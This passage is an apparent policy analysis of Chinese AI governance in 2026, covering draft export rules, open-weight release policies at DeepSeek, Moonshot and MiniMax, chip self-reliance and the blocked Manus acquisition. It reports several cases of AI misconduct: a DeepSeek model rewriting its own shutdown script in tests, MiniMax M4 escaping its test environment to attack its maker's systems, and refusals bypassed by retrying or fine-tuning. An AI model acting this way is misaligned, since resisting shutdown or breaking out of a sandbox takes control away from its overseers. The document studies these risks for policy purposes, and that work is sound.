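The ministry denies that the draft targets any country, but many observers connect it with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as limiting transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to competition with Washington. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) presents it as China's response to four years of American chip controls. On this view, the catalogue is a bargaining tool, since officials can grant or delay licences depending on what they get in return. The TikTok episode is good evidence that it can be used this way.

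Some evidence also suggests wider planning. In June, The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers had selected 63 technologies for possible restrictions. They combined patent analysis with expert review, examining more than 215,000 patent records for advanced materials alone. But the report does not connect their list with No. 48, and researchers often propose measures that governments never adopt.

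The exemptions weaken the bargaining explanation, at least for AI. A threat to withhold technology works only if the other side needs it and cannot get it another way. American companies can already download the published Chinese models and use the closed ones online, and the draft would still allow both. Beijing could gain more leverage over foreign investors who want to buy a Chinese start-up, or over solar manufacturers who need Chinese production methods. It could also narrow the exemptions later, and that threat would matter more to companies that had built their products on Chinese models.

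## Can China publish model weights and still keep control of them?

Once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor the Chinese government can recall them. The draft export rules would not cover published weights, because they exclude technology that is already public. China does keep control before publication, because the government can block a release and the developer can decide what to publish and when. In the second half of 2026, several Chinese developers began testing models for longer before publishing them, delaying the release of weights, or withholding some of a model's abilities.

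### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, ban abusive customers and repair the model. It can't do any of this with copies that other people download and run themselves. According to the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, this loss of control is permanent because people can copy the weights, share them and run them where nobody can monitor them.

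Only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model remain, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can often remove these too, with a little more training on examples in which the model complies. Sometimes no extra training is needed. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, the evaluators got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

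In a test that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without guardrails unless they build their own.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, control over the model passes to anyone who has a copy, including both criminals and hospitals that want to keep patients' records on site.

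Once a model's weights are published, the state loses much of its control over their spread, but it keeps some control over what the model says. Webster notes that Chinese developers build a degree of political discipline into their models before release. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models followed Communist Party messaging and that global downloads of them had surged anyway (Whitford 2025, *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says*). Users who dislike the political answers can try to remove them with further training, as they can with refusals.

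### What China gains from open release

Chinese models are now very popular with developers. In late November 2026, their weekly call volume (the amount of work that software sends them) was nine times that of foreign models, and they had ranked first for 31 weeks in a row, according to a Yicai headline that accompanies 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

The headline does not identify the platform or the users' countries, so the figure does not measure adoption abroad. Rankings of this kind usually come from services that let developers switch between many companies' models, so they leave out people who use a chatbot through its maker's own app and companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines. China's lead in AI use as a whole, if it has one, is probably far from nine to one.

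Open release also helps China's reputation and its AI companies. According to Webster, DeepSeek's open release in January 2025 showed that China was closer to the frontier than most people had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models then brought Chinese technology into everyday work around the world. People who build on Qwen may later buy Chinese cloud services or think better of China. The attention also helps start-ups find investors and staff. Open release suits companies short of chips because users who run a model themselves do not use the developer's hardware.

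Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing developer Z.ai (Zhipu), and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far than the other two. Low prices also make it harder for sellers to profit, and according to another Yicai headline from November, it was still unproven that Chinese models could make money.

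Beijing has some influence over users abroad who rely on these models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is using the draft export rules to make clear that it could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so. The threat applies only to future models. A start-up in Kenya that has already downloaded a model can keep using it, but would soon fall behind its competitors without new versions.

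### Could dissent trigger a clampdown?

Webster considers it unlikely that China will stop open releases once the models help dissidents to organise, although many observers have expected this. To reach a large audience in China, a dissident has to use platforms that verify people's identities and monitor what they post, and a better language model does not change that. Running one of the strongest models in private takes very expensive hardware. If discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, the party would be in danger even without AI.

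The political limits trained into the weights are the weakest part of this argument, since users can remove them, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on them. A dissident could use an uncensored model to write large numbers of leaflets quickly, but would still have no safe way to distribute them.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for a clampdown. To explain why there had not yet been one, he cites a British and American assessment of how far behind the best Chinese models were.

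### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released preliminary results on the model's ability to attack computer systems. One test measured how far a model could get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The other was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

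| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser test | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Full takeover of the target, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was ahead of the previous best open model but well behind the best closed ones. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven.

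One success in ten can be enough for an attacker who is free to keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Real networks are harder to attack, because failed attempts set off alarms. The simulated network had no defenders, contained a deliberate path for the attacker, and gave the model its initial access. The test also included only ten attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

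The results on safeguards may matter more than the ranking. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The evaluators had to switch off safeguards to test the American models, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

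This weakens the argument that a Chinese open model adds little risk as long as American closed models are better. The added risk depends on how much the model improves on the tools that criminals can already get without restrictions, and Kimi K3 improved on them.

### What would have to change

Webster's reasoning implies that officials would act if open release created a threat to China that they could no longer accept. That could happen if an open Chinese model caught up with the strongest closed models, or if someone used such a model to attack Chinese banks or power grids.

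The gap between open and closed models has been closing. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute sees the gap as time for defenders to find and fix flaws using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It does not assume that open models will keep up, because closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026.

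In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, says China may come to see such models as too dangerous to release, especially in open form, as their cyber and biological risks approach those of Anthropic's Mythos. He says China would then be making "the same calculation as the US". Schaefer also forecasts more testing and stricter limits on publication. But Anthropic itself restricted Mythos. If China follows that example, the first limits would come from companies, which is roughly what happened later in the year.

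### Do open models help defenders?

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them improves security. A company can use an open-weight model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to a supplier. It can also adapt the model to its systems and rely on it not to change suddenly. Outside researchers can examine the weights for hidden problems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an example from July 2026, when Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off an attack by OpenAI's models.

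The argument is stronger in China. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected American organisations, so a Chinese bank could not use it to check its own software. TC260's 2026 framework lists a related danger, that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. Strong Chinese models help correct that imbalance.

However, a developer could give the bank and other vetted defenders a private copy of a good model without publishing the weights. Vetting tends to favour large, well-connected institutions, though, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software might never get approval. Public release would give them access, but attackers would get the model on the same day. An attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, and a hospital may take months to install a repair. So the defensive benefits are a good reason for wide access and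 for giving defenders a head start, but they don't by themselves justify publishing the most dangerous models immediately.

### Open source in the 2026 framework

TC260 finds fault with the safeguards of both open and closed models, and does not choose between them. Two other risks on its list are also worse for published weights. Attackers can alter a model's weights or plant a backdoor in them, and could then pass off the altered copy as the original. Models can also reveal sensitive information from their training data. A developer that discovers such a leak can quickly add a filter to a model it hosts, but not to copies people have downloaded.

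The committee's warnings about cyberattacks apply to models of either kind. It expects AI to let people without technical skills order complex attacks in ordinary language, and to help attackers build and spread autonomous cyberweapons.

The framework is voluntary guidance, so it cannot make any use illegal or stop a company from publishing a model. Other laws can punish someone who carries out an attack, but by then the weights are already in circulation.

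### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing a model

DeepSeek has set its own conditions in a policy on systemic risk, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It published a 12-page summary of the policy on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

The policy treats a hosted service and a download as separate releases, so a model that passes for one does not automatically pass for the other. For each of the four risks, DeepSeek compares the new model with the best existing open-weight models and with the frontier models that people can use only through a controlled service. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

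| Tier | Level in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

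A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The L2 safeguards should preferably still work after release, which rules out relying on filters around a hosted service. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's policy does not apply to Moonshot, but if it did, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have been in L2, because in July it was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 and worse than the best American models. Moonshot would have had to test it without guardrails and get a committee's approval before publishing it.

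Testing models without guardrails is probably the policy's best feature. 刘 reports that DeepSeek runs these tests on every model it intends to publish, in all four risk areas, so it assesses something close to what the public will download. DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that tends to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted service but is less reassuring for a published model, because someone with the weights can change what the model tends to do. Capability should therefore matter more than tendency in assessments of published models.

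One weakness of the tiers is that a model's tier depends on what other companies release. Suppose the strongest open model scores 40 on a test of cyber capability, the strongest closed model scores 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 60. DeepSeek's model is in L2 and needs the extra checks. If a less careful competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 65 the day before DeepSeek's release, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, even though it is as dangerous as before.

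DeepSeek could reply that its model now adds little danger, since criminals can already download a better one. That is often true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The policy partly addresses this by having DeepSeek's risk estimates record a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one. A limit that stays fixed when competitors release stronger models would also help.

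The policy is also hard for outsiders to check. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, law and product, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for each release, but it records the L3 safety margin internally. 程 asks how anyone will measure that margin. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and no regulator can fine DeepSeek for breaking this one.

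DeepSeek intends to keep publishing model weights. It argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect models, keep data under local control and reduce dependence on a single supplier. The policy is meant to preserve those benefits, and DeepSeek could still release most of its models under it, because few Chinese models have reached the frontier in any of the four risk areas.

### Delays and limits at other companies

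Z.ai had already tried a short delay in August 2026. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then published them under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks is long enough to find some serious problems and warn the makers of vulnerable software, but the delay gives Z.ai no control over the model after the weights are published.

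Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced new restrictions against misuse. Liu Wei, who heads a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that companies were setting stricter standards for their most advanced models without abandoning open source.

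### MiniMax M4

MiniMax went further with M4, which it launched on 3 December 2026, the day DeepSeek published its policy. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active for each token, and MiniMax says it is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. At launch, customers could use it through an API but could not download it. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026) reports that MiniMax promised to release the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) also reports a plan to publish them in a few weeks.

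Ma reports that in testing, M4 found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broke some published encryption schemes, and escaped its test environment to attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax strengthened those systems in response. It also reduced some cybersecurity abilities in the public version and reserved a separate "Cyber" edition for a few approved research institutions in China.

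The rules for M4 depend on who receives it and in what form. The table applies the filing rules, the current registration duty and the draft export catalogue to each case.

| Release | Rules in force | Under the draft catalogue | MiniMax's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service for the public in China | Filing | Not an export | Reduce some cyber abilities |
| API for customers abroad | No filing | Not an export of model technology | Same reduced version |
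| Published weights | Registration with MOFCOM | Automatic licence | Wait for safety evaluations |
| Cyber edition for approved Chinese institutions | No filing if it stays closed to the public | Not an export | Admit only approved institutions |
| Cyber edition installed abroad | Registration with MOFCOM | Ordinary licence, or possibly a ban | Not offered |

M4 is above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold for restricted models, so it would count as one regardless of the compute and ranking tests. The announcement of MiniMax's October registration did not say whether the registration covered M4.

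The Cyber edition is harder to classify. The draft would restrict exports of models that are good at finding vulnerabilities and ban exports of models that are good at writing malicious code. A model that is good at the first is likely to be good at the second, so officials would have to decide which item applies. The same question could come up for the public weights if they kept enough of M4's abilities. An automatic licence for large models would be of little use if another item banned the export.

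None of these rules required MiniMax to delay the weights, pay for outside tests or create a separate edition. Liu describes the new limits as "self-initiated", which is plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm, because MOFCOM had been discussing foreign downloads of weights with leading companies since the summer. Either way, the safety of the release currently depends on MiniMax's judgement.

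Whether the limits on M4 survive the publication of its weights depends on how MiniMax has reduced the model's abilities. If a filter on MiniMax's servers blocks dangerous requests, the protection will disappear when people download the weights. If the company trained the model to refuse, users can probably reverse that. Removing the ability itself would last longer. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them, so it could conceivably leave a security specialist out of the public version. But a model that writes excellent software already has many of the skills needed to attack software, and further training might restore the rest.

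The evaluators should therefore try to restore the missing abilities before MiniMax publishes anything. If they succeed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing time, a criminal group could do the same, and the public version would offer little more protection than the Cyber edition. MiniMax would then have to weaken the model further, wait until defenders had repaired the flaws it can find, or break its promise to publish the weights.

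## Does replacing foreign chips give China more control, and what does it cost in capability?

Replacing foreign chips gives China more control over its AI supply, but it does little to help users control AI systems. It also reduces AI capability, because Chinese factories cannot make enough chips and the ones they make lag behind Nvidia's best. MiniMax could decide for itself when to publish M4's weights, but American and Chinese officials influence which chips it can use to train its next model.

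### Bank computers and the first "secure and controllable" rules

Chinese officials applied the phrase "secure and controllable" to banks' computers before they applied it to AI. In September 2014 the banking regulator told banks to use more "secure and controllable" technology, and in December it issued detailed procurement guidelines. These required the filing of source code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). By 2019, 75 per cent of banks' information technology was supposed to be secure and controllable, according to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015).

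Under China's new technology rules for banks, a product could qualify if a company developed it in China or opened its source code to Chinese inspectors, according to Gulf Times' *China suspends new bank tech rules after backlash*. The rules followed Edward Snowden's disclosure that American spy agencies had planted code in exported technology. Inspection only partly addresses that fear, because the program a bank installs may differ from the one the inspectors read. Inspection also doesn't help if the supplier stops sending updates.

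Foreign companies saw the rules as protectionism. ITWeb reported that 31 business associations from the United States, Japan and Europe asked Beijing to suspend them. According to Pinsent Masons, American business groups argued that restricting foreign products would weaken cybersecurity and cut Chinese technology firms off from the world market.

Chinese banks probably objected too, because their most important systems ran on IBM servers and Oracle databases, according to The Star's *China suspends bank-technology rules that sparked backlash* (2015). A database that records customers' balances is harder to replace than office equipment such as printers. In April 2015 the regulators suspended the guidelines for revision, and a CAC official explained the decision to foreign trade associations, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*.

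China kept this goal after the suspension. Article 25 of the National Security Law, adopted that July, calls for core network and information technology, critical infrastructure and important information systems to be "secure and controllable". The law is binding, but Article 25 sets no percentage and bans no foreign product. Article 59 provides for national security reviews of foreign investment and key technologies, and these reviews later became important for AI companies.

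### How the national standards define a controllable product

In 2018 the standards authorities issued GB/T 36630, a series of recommended standards for judging whether an IT product is secure and controllable. It has a general part and separate parts for central processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. The general part defines the term by three rights of the user:

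- Control over data: the supplier must not use the product to take the user's data without permission.
- Control over the product: the supplier must not secretly operate or manipulate it.
- Freedom of choice: the supplier must not exploit the user's dependence, for example by withdrawing support to force an upgrade.

Each product part sets out indicators and a method for assessing them. According to the scope of NDLS's *信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标 第5部分* (2018), the part on general-purpose computers, assessors judge how secure and controllable a product is, rather than simply classing it as domestic or foreign. The standards took effect in April 2019 and are voluntary.

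The series has no part on AI chips, but the three rights apply to them too. A data centre that buys Nvidia processors would lose control over its data if the chips secretly sent information abroad, and over the product if someone in America could switch the chips off. Its freedom of choice is already limited, because engineers have written much of the world's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting that code. A Chinese chip with its own closed software could make the data centre just as dependent on a different supplier.

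### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

Chinese officials began acting publicly against Nvidia's AI chips in July 2025. The CAC summoned the company over possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, and cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the CAC published no proof of one.

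The next steps were mostly unpublished guidance. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told major technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, according to Reuters, officials told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion.

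The data-centre guidance resembles the bank rules, but it starts with buildings that have few customers or none, where replacing chips is cheaper than in the systems already in daily use that the bank regulator wanted to change.

The dispute then moved to the H200, a much stronger chip. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers and had approved ten firms by May 2026. But in July, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

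Beijing itself was now a large part of what limited China's supply of foreign chips. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. In July, officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

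Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules permit, with a combined list price of over 35 billion dollars. In mainland China's unofficial market, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. At those prices, a company buying 10,000 chips would pay roughly five billion yuan more than in 2025.

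### American controls push the same way

The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the effect was modest at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that stayed within the limits. But each new restriction made foreign chips less reliable to depend on. A Chinese engineer who prefers Nvidia's software may still learn Huawei's if next year's order of Nvidia chips might not arrive.

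Chinese companies also got around the restrictions by renting computing power abroad. A developer in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against this, effective three days later. Data centres outside the United States now need an American licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

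Nvidia had reportedly already required its cloud provider customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the November rule, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some American licences.

An analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. If a developer lost 30 per cent of its capacity and could replace none of it, a training run that took ten weeks on the full capacity would take

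10 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 14.3 weeks.

The delay could be longer for a developer that trains mainly abroad and uses its chips at home to serve customers. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when its next models finish training, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned that it might scale back its long-term data centre plans, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips in Malaysia that would have served ByteDance.

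Beijing's own import limits deprive Chinese firms of computing power on a scale similar to what the American rule puts at risk. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had projected that Chinese firms would be able to use overseas computing power equal to about one million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong represent more than half that amount.

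Beijing also made companies more exposed to that rule. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s under its American licence, but Beijing required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. This protects the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers, but Washington can more easily interfere with a chip in a foreign data centre than with one in Shanghai that already belongs to a Chinese company.

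### The gap between Chinese and American chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C is a useful comparison because developers have used it widely. The first three figures for each chip come from its manufacturer. The last column is an illustrative estimate of how long 10,000 chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the compute threshold in China's draft export rules. The estimate assumes that training uses 40 per cent of the Nvidia chips' theoretical speed and 30 per cent of the Huawei chip's.

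| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB | 1,950 days |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 800 trillion | 128 GB | 3.2 TB | 480 days |
| Nvidia H200 | About 990 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB | 290 days |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2,250 trillion | 288 GB | 8.0 TB | 130 days |

On paper, the 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's arithmetic speed and is far faster than the H20. The gap with the B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is larger, but American rules bar that chip from China. The 30 per cent assumed for Huawei is the figure its researchers reported in 2025 when they trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend processors. They later improved on it. At 40 per cent, the 910C would need about 360 days.

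Newer Chinese chips are not necessarily as capable as Nvidia's. Huawei said in September 2025 that its planned Ascend 950 series would perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the speed of Nvidia's H200. The version due in late 2026 would have 144 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China when the company presented it in September 2026, but that does not mean it matches Nvidia's chips.

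Companies can compensate by connecting more chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it performed about 1.7 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used 3.9 times as much electricity. For the same amount of arithmetic, Huawei's system therefore needed

3.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.3 times as much power.

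China can accept some of this cost because its electricity is cheap. Manufacturing more chips is harder. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest domestic chips. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Roughly the same number of H200s, which are faster, were waiting in Hong Kong.

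Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. If it sold nothing more there, the other suppliers would have to deliver

100 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.2 times as much

just to keep the total the same, and demand is growing. In the meantime, the shortage changes who has power within China. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba own large data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent capacity from these rivals. A start-up could escape dependence on an American supplier and become dependent on a Chinese competitor.

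Domestic chips can also depend on foreign parts to varying degrees. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart several Ascend 910Cs and found silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Those parts would not meet the stricter official goal of technology that is "independent and controllable". In April 2026 the State Council issued binding regulations on industrial and supply chain security (China Daily, *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security*, 2026), but regulations alone cannot provide the memory manufacturing capacity that China lacks.

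### Training a model and serving it

A company trains a model once or a few times, then runs it for users millions of times a day. Running the model is called inference, and it puts different demands on chips than training does.

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so one failed chip or slow connection can make many others wait. A software bug found halfway through may waste days of work. Inference is easier to divide, because one group of chips can answer a user in Wuhan while another answers a user in Xi'an. For inference, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed, because the system has to read the model's active parameters again for each new token. That is why the H20 was popular in China despite its slow arithmetic.

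In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with the authorities' encouragement, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. People familiar with the project cited instability, slow connections between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. This was one company's attempt with one generation of chips, and DeepSeek did not publish its own account.

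Chinese developers have trained models on domestic chips. Huawei trained its Pangu models on its own chips, and in January 2026 Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei's Ascend hardware. But an image generator may need far less computing power than a leading general-purpose model, and Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does.

For most of the leading Chinese models of 2026, the evidence is weaker. Companies can serve DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek trained it on them. Tencent's warning about its next models is better evidence on training, because the warning would make little sense if domestic chips could easily replace foreign ones. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, also told the Associated Press that Chinese AI firms remained "heavily dependent" on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

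Beijing's reported instruction to use foreign chips for training and Chinese ones for inference therefore makes sense. It gives domestic chipmakers customers and experience while limiting the damage to model development. It also means that if Nvidia's supply stops, a company with Chinese inference chips can keep its existing chatbot running, even if its next model is late.

### Does control over chips bring control over the system?

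The argument for replacing foreign chips is strongest when the danger comes from a foreign supplier or government. The table shows how well the argument holds for other dangers.

| Danger | What a domestic chip changes |
|---|---|
| A foreign government stops future sales | Removes the danger if China can also make the chip's parts and the machines that produce it |
| A foreign supplier switches chips off remotely | Removes that supplier's access |
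| An intruder exploits an accidental flaw | Little, unless the new design is safer |
| An agent ignores a stop command | Nothing by itself |
| A chatbot produces illegal content | Nothing by itself |

If an electricity company moves an AI agent from Nvidia to Ascend chips, the model's weights stay the same, apart from small differences in how the chips round numbers. If the agent tended to work around its shutdown script before the move, it will probably do so afterwards. The company still needs to limit the agent's permissions, keep logs and have a way to cut it off from the network.

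Supporters of self-reliance could reply that dependence on foreign chips is itself a loss of control, because the electricity company cannot control an agent it can no longer run. If the company trained its staff to rely on the agent and sold its old scheduling software, a foreign cut-off could do more harm than a badly behaved model. The economist Tan Kong Yam told Kok and colleagues that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders", and the November rule showed how quickly access to rented chips could disappear.

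This reply is persuasive about availability, especially for rented computing power, which a data centre's owner can withdraw in a day. Chips that a company has already bought and installed normally keep working after a ban on new sales, though they will wear out and may miss software updates. So bringing purchased Nvidia chips into China would also have reduced dependence for a few years, with a smaller loss of performance. Beijing's limits make more sense as a way to build a Chinese chip industry for the longer term than to secure this year's supply.

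A domestic chip could also help with control over the AI system itself. Its designer could build in a tamper-resistant log of large training runs, or a limit on how many chips can work together without authorisation. Chinese regulators could require such features from Huawei more easily than from Nvidia, and could inspect a data centre in Guizhou more easily than one in Malaysia. But these features would have to be designed and tested for the purpose, and the reported guidance on domestic chips does not require them. They would mainly let the state stop a developer, so a user would still need a working stop button.

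The same features would also create the kind of risk the CAC raised about the H20. For example, an intruder could use a remote switch meant to let regulators stop a dangerous model to shut down a hospital's computers.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

China also tries to keep AI companies and the people who build them from moving beyond its control. This is closest to control over supply, because a company's methods and engineers are inputs, like chips. The state went to great lengths to control Manus even after the company had left.

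Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022, developed the early version of Manus. A related company in Singapore later took over operating it. By December 2025, the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, according to Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*. When it announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta, both buyer and seller appeared to be outside China.

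The Ministry of Commerce said in January 2026 that it would assess Meta's acquisition of Manus under the rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On 27 April the office for foreign investment security reviews prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it.

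The published decision gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" without naming the Singapore company. Chambers infers that the regulators treated the Chinese research, the move abroad and the sale as a single matter. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", which would let regulators treat the purchase of a Singapore company as an indirect purchase of a Chinese project. Article 59 of the National Security Law gives them the underlying power to review such a purchase.

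The existing export catalogue was a weaker basis. Its entry on AI interaction covers technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, so it may not have applied to a general-purpose agent. The October draft, which lists agent technology by what it can do, would make a similar case easier to classify. In April the authorities relied only on the investment review, and the law allows no appeal against the review's result.

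China's decision to block Meta's acquisition of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in its AI sector under the 2021 review measures, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, by the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, called the decision unusual in its timing and force but denied that it was a general ban on AI companies going abroad. Other founders could reasonably conclude that moving a company to Singapore does not free it from Chinese review.

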